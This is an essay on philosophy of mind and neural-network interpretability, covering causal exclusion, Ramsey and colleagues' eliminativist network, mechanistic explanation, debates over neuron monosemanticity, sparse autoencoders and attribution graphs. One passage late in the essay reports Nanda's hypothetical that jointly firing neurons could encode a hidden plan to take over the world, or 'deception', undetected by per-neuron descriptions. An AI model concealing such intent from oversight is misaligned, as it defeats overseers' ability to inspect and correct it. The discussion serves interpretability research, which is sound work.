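Kim's other challenge concerns causes. Suppose that pain makes someone pull back a hand. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, some neural event was enough to move the hand. If the pain is not identical to that event, either the movement had two sufficient causes, as a death does when two fatal bullets hit at once, or the pain did nothing. It is hard to believe that every action has two sufficient causes. Kim concluded that materialists who reject reduction have to explain what is left for the mental state to cause.

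Stephen Yablo's answer uses a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. A scarlet patch is enough to make it peck, but the patch's being red explains the peck better, because the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Similarly, suppose that a neuron's activation of 7.3 leads a model to choose "are", and that any activation above 2 would have had the same effect. "The neuron signalled a plural" then explains the choice better than "the activation was 7.3", because the exact value made no difference. This explanation doesn't add a further cause to the physical ones. To support it, researchers have to vary the exact activation while keeping it above the threshold, and find that the verb stays the same.

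### A network without separable beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues based an argument for eliminativism on a neural network small enough to inspect weight by weight. The argument challenges propositional modularity, a set of assumptions they attribute to everyday psychology: that beliefs, desires and similar states have meanings, are functionally discrete, and cause other such states and behaviour.

Functional discreteness means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time. Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. It also means that one belief can be active while another is idle. In another example, a butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so either belief could lead him to conclude that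 the butler is lying. Everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which belief did. Discreteness does not involve encapsulation, since a belief could be discrete even if every process in the mind had access to it.

Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 adjustable weights and biases in total. Each proposition was encoded as 16 binary digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. For example, "dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. Ramsey and colleagues trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". They stopped when its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also generalised a little, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales", though it had been trained on neither.

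In a semantic network, an older kind of model, each proposition has its own node. A programmer can delete that node without changing the rest, or check whether a particular search activated it. Network A has no separate node for each proposition. Every answer draws on many weights and hidden units, each of which contributes to answers about many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of one proposition played a causal role in a given computation.

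They then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the new proposition. But two networks can end up with different weights throughout even when they learn identical propositions, because their training started from different random values. The widespread differences between A and B are therefore weak evidence of how B stores its seventeenth proposition.

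The two networks also support an argument about kinds. Indefinitely many networks could encode the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues say that these share no feature that the theory of such networks can describe. Everyday psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group, but for the network theorist they would be a chaotic collection. Ramsey and colleagues credit Fodor with suggesting this form of the argument, even though he had concluded from much the same observation that psychology doesn't need to match the kinds of the level below, and so doesn't need to reduce to it. The eliminativist conclusion follows only if networks are themselves the psychological theory, with no other level at which the belief could be a kind.

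Ramsey and colleagues make that assumption openly. They argue that if the best models of human memory store information across many weights, have hidden units that stand for nothing in particular, and describe cognition itself and not just its implementation, then there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. They take no position on whether the best models will be like this.

### Whether the beliefs were there all along

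Some critics suggest that the belief that dogs have fur might be the pattern of activation that the sentence produces in the four hidden units. Ramsey and colleagues reply that people keep beliefs for years without using them, while a network has only one such pattern at a time. Others suggest that the belief is the network's standing disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions last, but Ramsey and colleagues see no way to say that one was active and another idle when the network gave an answer. This account would therefore not capture the difference between Clouseau reasoning from his belief about the hotel and reasoning from his belief about the train.

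A more damaging possibility is that the network stores propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. Ramsey and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they place the burden of proof on the critic.

A small example shows why the concession is important. Take a network with two inputs, one output and two weights, w = (4, 2). It has learned to output 6 for the input (1, 1), since 4 + 2 = 6, and 2 for the input (1, −1), since 4 − 2 = 2. Both weights contribute to both outputs, so neither stores just one item. But w is also the sum of (3, 3) and (1, −1). The pattern (3, 3) produces all of the first output and adds nothing to the second, while (1, −1) does the reverse. Subtracting (3, 3) from w changes both weights, but it deletes the first item and leaves the second unchanged. The two items are therefore functionally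 discrete, although this can't be seen from the individual weights.

This works because the two inputs are perpendicular. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active inputs, and the hidden units are nonlinear, so there may be no clean separation. Still, the example shows that "no item is separate" does not follow from "every weight serves many items". Researchers who examined neurons one at a time could make the same mistake about a transformer.

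Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, attacks that step directly. She argues that the fact that a representation is spread out doesn't settle whether it has effects, and that Ramsey and colleagues never argue that spread-out representations have none. Egan also denies that something discrete at one level must be discrete at the level below. Her example is the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as a single cause even if the chemical structure that realises it has no special significance in biochemistry. The example is unfortunate, because the sickle-cell mutation is a change to a single letter of DNA and one of the best understood in biochemistry. The general point still holds, and Egan supports it with a small distributed network, built by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation.

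Egan argues that everyday psychology implies nothing about how the brain realises beliefs, so no discovery about neural architecture could refute it. This seems too generous to everyday psychology. If a search at every level found no difference between reasoning from the hotel and reasoning from the train, that would count against the assumption that they differ.

Later work on language models has found some of the hidden structure that Ramsey and colleagues thought unlikely. The plural entries that Solinsky and Pakhomov removed from Pythia-70m are patterns across many units, and removing them changed the verb. However, they represent a property, not a whole proposition, and are present only while the model processes a plural word. A belief under propositional modularity would have to persist in the weights, concern something like the location of Henry's keys, and be removable without disturbing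 much else.

### Subsymbols and implementation

The dispute over Network A is part of a larger dispute about connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. Opponents of connectionism defended Classical models, in which thinking is manipulating symbols according to rules, as a conventional computer program does.

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, placed connectionist models at a level of their own, below concepts but above nerve cells. Where a Classical model might use one symbol for "coffee", a connectionist model would use the activity of many units, which Smolensky called subsymbols, each standing for some finer-grained feature. Subsymbols take part in numerical calculation, not symbol manipulation. On this view, Classical descriptions of a network are often good approximations but not exact. Stich, in *From connectionism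 to eliminativism*, replied that if such models succeeded across a broad range of psychology, the consequences might be much more revolutionary than Smolensky suggested.

In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn objected from the Classical side in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Both camps accept representations, they argue, since connectionists say that their units represent things, and subsymbolic theories only "slice them thinner". They think the important question is whether the representations have parts that combine in a regular way. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Classical models explain this because both thoughts contain the same symbols in different positions, but nothing about being a network guarantees it. They allow that networks might describe the machinery that runs a Classical mind, but connectionism would then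 be a theory of implementation and would leave psychological theory unchanged.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's charge that neural networks merely implement symbol systems relies on multiple realisation. If the mind is a symbol system, it could run on neurons or silicon with no difference to its psychology. Ramsey and colleagues argued that if networks like their network A are good models of memory, then beliefs do not exist. They expected Fodor and Pylyshyn to welcome this conditional, since anyone who is certain that beliefs exist can conclude from it that such networks are bad models of memory.

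Current language models easily handle pairs like "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so a network can behave systematically even if its architecture doesn't guarantee it. But a model could behave this way either by implementing a symbol system or by merely approximating one. To find out which, researchers would have to check whether the model uses the same internal state for "John" in both positions, with a separate state for the role, or whether the two are so entangled that changing one always changes the other. The answer may vary from task to task.

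### Parts of a mechanism

From the 1990s, philosophers including Bechtel and Carl Craver moved the discussion away from laws. Biologists rarely derive one theory from another. They explain how something happens by describing a mechanism, a set of parts whose organised activities produce it. Such an explanation can include lower-level detail without making the higher level redundant. A neuron's firing can be one step in an account of memory, and the opening and closing of ion channels can explain that step.

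Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe two main strategies for finding mechanisms. Decomposition breaks a capacity into simpler ones, and localisation assigns each of these to a part of the system. Researchers may then attempt recomposition, which rebuilds the capacity from the parts they think they have found. Kästner and Crook illustrate all three with a study by Chris Olah and colleagues of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images.

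Olah's team generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, and used them to sort the neurons into families, such as detectors of lines or curves. They then traced the curve detectors' connections back to the earlier neurons that fed them. In their account, simple edge filters combine into line detectors, which combine with early curve detectors to form full curve detectors. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences describe its algorithm.

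To check whether the neurons were instead detecting particular curved objects, the team tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fills, and the neurons kept responding. Finally, a team member set the weights of an empty network by hand, using only the proposed algorithm, and its curve detectors responded much as the original ones did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test because a wrong account would probably have failed it. The result is strong evidence that the algorithm can detect curves, but on its own it is weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because different arrangements can produce similar responses. The case for that claim also depends on the traced connections.

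Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) proposes a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. A part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. Both conditions are necessary. Stopping someone's heart will stop them reading, but starting to read doesn't noticeably change what the heart does, so the heart is a background condition for reading and not part of its mechanism.

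The layer-13 head in Pythia-1b seems to pass both halves of the test. Replacing the circuit's activations shifts the model towards the wrong verb, and changing "key" to "keys" changes what the head carries. A neuron with the same activation on every sentence would fail one half. Zeroing it might break agreement by upsetting later layers, but its activation never varies with the subject, so it would be a background condition like the heart. A neuron that fires for every plural noun but doesn't affect any verb would fail the other half.

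The top-down half of the test has a technical weakness. Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter pointed out that any change to what a whole system does also changes its parts, so this half is not a clean experiment on a separate cause. In a transformer, changing the input affects both the neuron and the verb. The top-down half therefore shows only that the neuron's activity correlates with the behaviour, and evidence of causation has to come from intervening on the neuron.

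Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, applies the same strategies to image classifiers and language models, and asks whether neural networks are mechanisms at all. Strict mechanists want explanations to identify physical parts, but an artificial neuron is a number in a matrix calculation, and usually no particular piece of the chip corresponds to it. Rabiza answers that a description of a network is a "mechanism sketch". Such a sketch specifies what the parts do, which is usually all an interpretability researcher needs, and leaves out the physical details of the hardware.

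In neuroscience the neuron is a cell, and an identity theorist can hope to find the mind's physical basis there. An artificial neuron is defined by its function and can be physically realised in many ways, because the same model can run on different chips. Someone who explains a transformer's grammar by its neurons has therefore moved from a larger functional part to smaller ones, without reaching the physical level. So neuron-level descriptions don't get priority on the ground that only neurons are physically real.

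### Whether pluralism lets a claim be false

Many interpretability researchers hope to find the one true set of parts. Williams and colleagues trace this hope to phrases such as "ground truth" features, and argue that it affects how researchers read their results. When a learned dictionary has more entries, one apparent feature can split into several narrower ones. This is a problem if there is exactly one correct list of features, but much less of one if a mechanism has several levels, in the way that "bird" and "sparrow" can both be good categories. Williams and colleagues propose an alternative they call explanatory pluralism, in which the choice of parts can vary with the problem. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

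Pluralism could make every decomposition impossible to refute, because if one set of parts fails to predict what a model does, its supporters can say that it was meant for another purpose. Pluralism avoids this only if it applies to the choice of vocabulary and not to the claims people make in it. For example, the hypothesis that certain InceptionV1 neurons detect particular curved objects was a sensible claim about components, but tests with artificial curves showed that it was false, whatever purpose the decomposition was meant to serve.

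Two vocabularies can also conflict. Suppose one dictionary has a single "plural" feature and a larger one has separate features for plural people and plural things. These are compatible if the first feature is just the other two combined. But if a researcher claims that the model handles people and things independently, removing the "plural people" feature should not affect agreement with "keys". If it does, the claim is wrong, even if the larger dictionary is useful for other work.

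Usefulness for intervention is a particularly lenient standard. Adding a large vector to the residual stream can push a model towards plural verbs even if the model never uses that direction in its own computation. Such a vector would be useful for steering the model but would describe its mechanism badly. Pluralists can accept this, because causal understanding is also one of their aims, but then they have to say which of the three aims a given decomposition meets.

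Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. His main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. These rules determine every later state of the grid. A certain group of five cells, called the glider, reappears every four steps one square further along a diagonal. On a grid of 10,000 cells, someone who knows this can predict where a lone glider will be after 200 steps without working out two million cell values. The glider is therefore real in Dennett's sense, although the rules mention only cells.

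Patterns can be imperfect. A row of alternating black and white bars with a few wrong dots still has a short description, "bars, except here and here". As errors accumulate, the list of exceptions grows until the description is no shorter than a list of every dot. Dennett also holds that two observers can find different real patterns in the same data, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few. This gives pluralists most of what they want, but it excludes vocabularies that don't shorten the description.

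A neural network's weights determine every activation for any given input, just as the rules of a cellular automaton determine every cell. Describing the network in terms of parts therefore adds no facts, and is justified only if it makes the network's behaviour easier to predict. The description "these ten neurons fire for plural nouns" does this for ten neurons in Pythia-1b, because it replaces a list of their activations for every noun. Ten randomly chosen neurons would probably have no such summary.

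Compression alone does not establish a mechanism. The neuron that fires for plurals has a very short description but affects nothing. Kästner and Crook treat patterns in Dennett's sense only as candidates for components, which researchers must test by experiment. If a real pattern also passes Craver's test in both directions, there is good reason to count it as a part of the network, whatever its size.

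The length of a description also depends on the vocabulary. Anyone can describe a complicated state in one word by inventing a word for it. A fair count has to include the definitions of the terms, the description that uses them and the list of exceptions. A few neurons need almost no definition, because the architecture already picks them out. A learned dictionary with a hundred thousand entries may describe each sentence very briefly, but the length of the dictionary counts towards the total.

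## Evidence from what makes a neuron fire

The simplest description of a neuron is a phrase for the inputs that activate it, such as "plural nouns". Researchers have reported finding such phrases for anywhere from almost none to nearly all of a network's neurons. They studied different networks, but they also used different rules for choosing inputs and for deciding what counts as a single meaning.

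### From top inputs to a score

To describe a neuron, a researcher first runs a large collection of text or images through the network and keeps the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. A person or a language model then proposes a description that fits those inputs. Finally, the researcher tests the description on inputs that were not used to write it.

With image models, researchers can also adjust the pixels of a picture to raise a neuron's activation, a technique called feature visualisation. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* (2021) used it alongside the images that most activated each neuron to study CLIP, a vision system. One neuron responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

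In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), OpenAI automated the procedure for GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of what makes the neuron fire. It then used only that description to estimate how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of a passage. The score measured how closely the estimates followed the real activations, with 1 for a perfect match. For example, the description "plural nouns" would score well for a neuron that fires strongly on "keys" and "farmers" and hardly at all on the words between them.

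Testing the description on new inputs is essential, because some phrase will fit almost any twenty examples. Even a perfect score shows only that the description predicts the neuron's activity, not that the rest of the network uses that activity.

### Dataset, threshold and sign

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, an older language model from Google. They found that a neuron could seem to represent one simple concept when the sentences that activated it most came from one collection of text, and something quite different when they came from another. They attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to the collections, which each cover only a small part of possible English. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) count this result among the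 reasons researchers moved away from neurons.

Suppose a neuron responds both to dates in court rulings and to football scores. In a collection of rulings, the inputs that activate it most will all be dates, and it will seem to respond only to dates. Testing that explanation on new rulings won't expose the mistake, so the new inputs have to come from a different source.

A mixture of experts can produce a similar effect by itself, because its router determines which tokens each neuron receives. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that expert neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from sorting the tokens into groups. inneratom-ai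 has not yet repeated this check on the model in Goodfire's main study of neurons, where the router's choices depend less on which token it is handling.

The threshold for "firing" also affects the result. Suppose a neuron exceeds half its maximum activation on one token in 10,000. Someone who studies activations above half the maximum will see only those tokens. Someone who studies the top 1% will see 100 tokens in every 10,000, 99 of them with weaker activations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump that responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

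The third choice is whether to separate positive activations from negative ones. A gated neuron may look polysemantic to anyone who ignores the sign, so Cammarata counts its two poles separately. But the percentage of poles with one job can be higher than the percentage of neurons with one job. If 90% of poles had one job each, and a neuron's two poles were independent, both poles would have one job each in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs, one for each sign.

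### The evidence that turned researchers away from neurons

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues examined single neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 and found many of them easy to understand. A famous exception, neuron 4e:55, responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", as quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. They also presented a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

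OpenAI's automated descriptions then gave the pessimists numerical evidence. Just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's neurons, about a third of 1%, had a description that scored at least 0.8. Cammarata, who started the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7%, or roughly 5,200 neurons, by the project's most generous measure. OpenAI's researchers noted that a low-scoring neuron might represent many concepts, or a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4 was also worse than humans at writing the descriptions, so some of the low scores were probably due to poor descriptions.

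Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, from the same year, used a human rater to score neurons in a very small, one-layer language model. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which, according to Cammarata, means the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Entries from a sparse autoencoder scored much higher.

These results were good evidence that the methods of 2023 could not describe most neurons in two language models, one of them tiny, but weaker evidence about neurons in general. The OpenAI team had already found that training models with different activation functions improved the scores, so at least part of the problem came from how particular networks were designed.

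### Cammarata's rereading

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and published the essay on 15 October 2026. It withdraws much of this case, including Cammarata's own part in it, and presents the alternative as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata looked again at the pictures that excite neuron 4e:55 for one thing they might have in common, and almost at once saw a V shape. A cat's face tapers to the chin, and so does the front of a car seen from an angle. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes lower its activation. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each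 detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share.

The essay also reinterprets the circuit with the car and the dogs. Cammarata says no later neuron reads the combination that supposedly hid the car, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

Researchers had found almost no readable neurons in the last layer of the vision network InceptionV1. Cammarata trained versions with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition because they have too few neurons, neurons in the small networks should respond to unrelated things. Cammarata found that they responded to broader categories instead. For example, a small network might have one neuron that responded to every kind of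 car, while a larger network had separate neurons for different kinds.

This comparison could have had the opposite result, so it is better evidence than any reinterpretation of old pictures. But it depends on someone judging which neurons are readable, and it would be more convincing if raters who did not know a network's size repeated it. It also concerns image classifiers, which need far fewer concepts than a language model.

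For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. About 90% of the poles have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. Roughly 7% combine two related jobs, and Cammarata cannot yet explain 2% to 4%. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the choice of thresholds. Cammarata also examined small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97% were not arbitrary mixtures.

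Several apparent mixtures had simple explanations. In one frontier model, a neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali and on web addresses written in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this passage, the decoded addresses contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr". Some inputs that seemed unrelated to the Titanic neuron came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it looked only at earlier text.

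Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns one pattern, then patterns related to it, then patterns related to those. One neuron detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step is reasonable, even though the first and last patterns have nothing obvious in common. Under superposition, by contrast, a network puts two things in one neuron because they rarely occur together, so knowing one would tell us almost nothing about the other.

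A chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas, so a plausible chain constructed afterwards is weak evidence. The order of learning is better evidence, because the proposed history of the neuron would be wrong if "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy". Cammarata says that neurons are now easier to follow through training and that the pattern has held wherever Cammarata has looked, including in the least readable neurons of an InceptionV1 retrained with its original architecture.

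### The dispute over "one main job"

The essay was received enthusiastically, especially outside the field, but many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay offers little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

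In the essay, Cammarata partly anticipates Nanda's complaint, conceding that the count changes if one groups, for example, closely related idioms in two languages, but arguing that little depends on this. Cammarata cares more about why things share a neuron than about how many things there are. This is a fair defence of the claim that the sharing is not arbitrary, but the 90% figure is still hard to interpret without a fixed rule for what counts as one job. inneratom-ai have announced a labelling study of that figure but have not yet published results.

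Some readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but Mowshowitz rightly objects that the figures are not comparable. The 1.7% is for whole neurons in GPT-2 XL that passed a numerical test of GPT-4's descriptions. The 90% is for poles in a much newer model, and it measures how many functions a pole seems to have.

A closer comparison uses GPT-2 XL again. The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, took a random sample of 500 of its neurons and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The sampling margin of error is about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap between 1.7% and 70%. The model's weights have not changed either, so the rise must come from better descriptions, a more lenient standard, or both. Researchers could separate these by scoring the new descriptions with the 2023 procedure. If most scored above the old cutoff, better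 descriptions would explain most of the rise.

Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. A neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks could be part of a plan to take over the world when they fire together, and neither description would reveal it. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Most of those pairs probably don't matter, but we can't tell from the descriptions alone which ones do.

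Cammarata answers that explanations constrain one another, like the entries in a crossword, so understanding a whole network might be easier than finding "deception" among unexplained neurons. The essay calls the most ambitious version of this idea highly speculative, and *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata accepts that how much combinations matter is an open question. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work internally. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could explain nearly every neuron individually without understanding how the neurons work together.

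### When "V-shaped things" is one concept

Any set of inputs can have a label. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay about Cammarata's work, describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things. They seem unrelated, but all of them are made in Italy. "Made in Italy" would be a real discovery if the neuron also fired for Italian marble and ignored German sports cars. If it did the opposite, the phrase would only be a label for the list.

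Cammarata suggests treating a neuron's two or three meanings as one group, because the network presumably treats them as similar. This goes too far if the only evidence of similarity is that the meanings share a neuron, because then no neuron could be polysemantic. The similarity needs independent evidence, which might come from the order in which the neuron learned its inputs or from what later layers do with them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, accepts that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and it classifies neurons mainly by their roles in circuits.

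For neuron 4e:55, we can ask whether the shape predicts the activation better than the categories do. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V is what they share. That leaves at least three possibilities, which predict different activations. The numbers here are invented:

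| Image | Detects V shapes | Detects cats or cars | Responds to both shape and category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a pointed front | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Car with a rounded front | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Pointed tent | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Beach ball | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron's response to pool tables counts against a simple mixture of cats and cars. A defender of the mixture could add pool tables to the list, but would also have to add every new pointed object, while "V-shaped things" already covers them. The original list also included cat legs, which are not obviously V-shaped, so this description may still need an exception.

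### A test for mixtures

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Before seeing any results, researchers would write down two rival descriptions, one naming the shape and the other listing the categories. They would then make images of cats, cars and many unrelated objects, each in a pointed and a rounded version, with the same size, lighting and background. If only the shape matters, rounding the front of a car should remove most of the activation, and a pointed tent should excite the neuron about as much as a pointed car. If changing the shape and changing the category both affect the activation, the neuron responds to both, and neither description is complete.

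There is a precedent for this approach in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, where Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair studied the units of an image network as a physiologist would study brain cells. They found many units that were selective for the curvature of an object's boundary wherever the object appeared. However, researchers should not choose all the test images by intuition. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons 'want'*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling something a "cat neuron" can mislead, because people who pick the pictures may miss the patterns that excite the cell most. Wang and Carlos Ponce instead used the responses of neurons in primate brains to guide an image generator. Researchers could use the same technique to look for images that excite 4e:55 strongly but contain no V.

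The broader claim about Qwen3-32B needs a control, because a clever enough describer may find a theme in any set of inputs. Researchers could create artificial mixtures by pooling the top inputs of two randomly chosen neuron poles. They would give the same describer these mixtures and the inputs of real poles, all unlabeled, and score every description on new text. For an artificial mixture, the new text would have to include inputs from both source poles. If single-theme descriptions did well for 90% of real poles and 10% of artificial ones, Nanda's charge of looseness would be much weaker. If they did well for 80% of artificial ones, the 90% figure would mainly reflect the describer's skill at finding themes.

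## Evidence from features learned by a second model

Even if a neuron responds to unrelated things, the network may represent each one as a separate direction that involves many neurons. Researchers look for these directions by training a second, simpler model on the network's activations. They expect to find more directions than neurons because of superposition, which is easiest to see in two dimensions.

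### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record three features. It gives each feature a direction of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction. When only the first feature is active, the activation vector is f₁ and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A threshold at zero changes these to 1, 0 and 0, which correctly shows that only the first feature is active.

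When the first two features are both active, the vector is f₁ + f₂ = (0.5, 0.87), and the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The features now interfere, so the two active ones read at half strength. A threshold at zero still identifies them, but a component that responds only to readouts above 0.6 would miss both. When all three features are active, they cancel to (0, 0), the same vector as when none are active.

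Sharing two dimensions among three features works well if the features are rare. Suppose each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then 2.9% of inputs have exactly one active feature and only 0.03% have more than one, so interference affects about 1% of the inputs where any feature is active. If the network instead gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third, it would fail on about a third of those inputs. But if each feature were active half the time, sharing would work poorly because half of all inputs would have more than one active feature.

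This arithmetic shows when superposition would be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that language models use it. Cammarata now rejects superposition as the usual explanation for mixed neurons.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations alone. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of strengths, one for each entry in the dictionary:

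f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The function σ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector by adding up the entries' directions, which are the columns of W_dec:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to minimise

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)),

where S is a penalty that grows with the number or strength of the active entries, and λ sets how much that penalty counts.

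The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², relies on the assumption that an activation vector is a sum of fixed directions. It also measures only the size of a mistake, so a mistake along a direction that no later layer uses counts as much as an equally large mistake along the direction that determines whether the model outputs "is" or "are".

The sparsity penalty assumes that few parts are active at once and that a description with fewer active parts is more accurate. These assumptions are plausible for a feature such as "legal Latin" but less so for anything the network computes on nearly every token. Because σ rules out negative strengths, the method also assumes that a part can be present or absent but never reversed. A neuron whose positive and negative activations both matter would therefore need two entries.

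Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries for GPT-2 Small ranging from 768 to 98,304 entries, but only about 35 to 44 entries in each were active on a typical token. A researcher can read the text that activates an entry and name it, as with a neuron.

### From features to an explanation

A list of active features shows what a network has represented, but not how it computed one feature from another. A transcoder helps with this by learning to predict an MLP's output from its input, again through a few active features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output of that layer and every later one.

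Researchers replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder and study the resulting "replacement model". For each prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, and hold the attention weights at their original values. This correction guarantees that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

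An attribution graph maps how the active features affect one another and the output. The edge from feature s to feature t has the value

a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of s and w_st is the strength of the connection between them. Because everything else is fixed, a feature's total input is just the sum of the edges that lead into it. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. Their default setting removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

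*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using 30 million features. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or first worked out that the state is Texas. In the graph, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "say Austin". The graph also shows a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

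The researchers then tested the graph on the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and switched on the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

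The swap is the most convincing of these tests because many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output "Sacramento". The result is good evidence that this model represents the state as a separate step on this prompt. However, Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

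"Texas" in this account is a group of features that the researchers put together by hand, which they call a supernode. On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried automatic grouping, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

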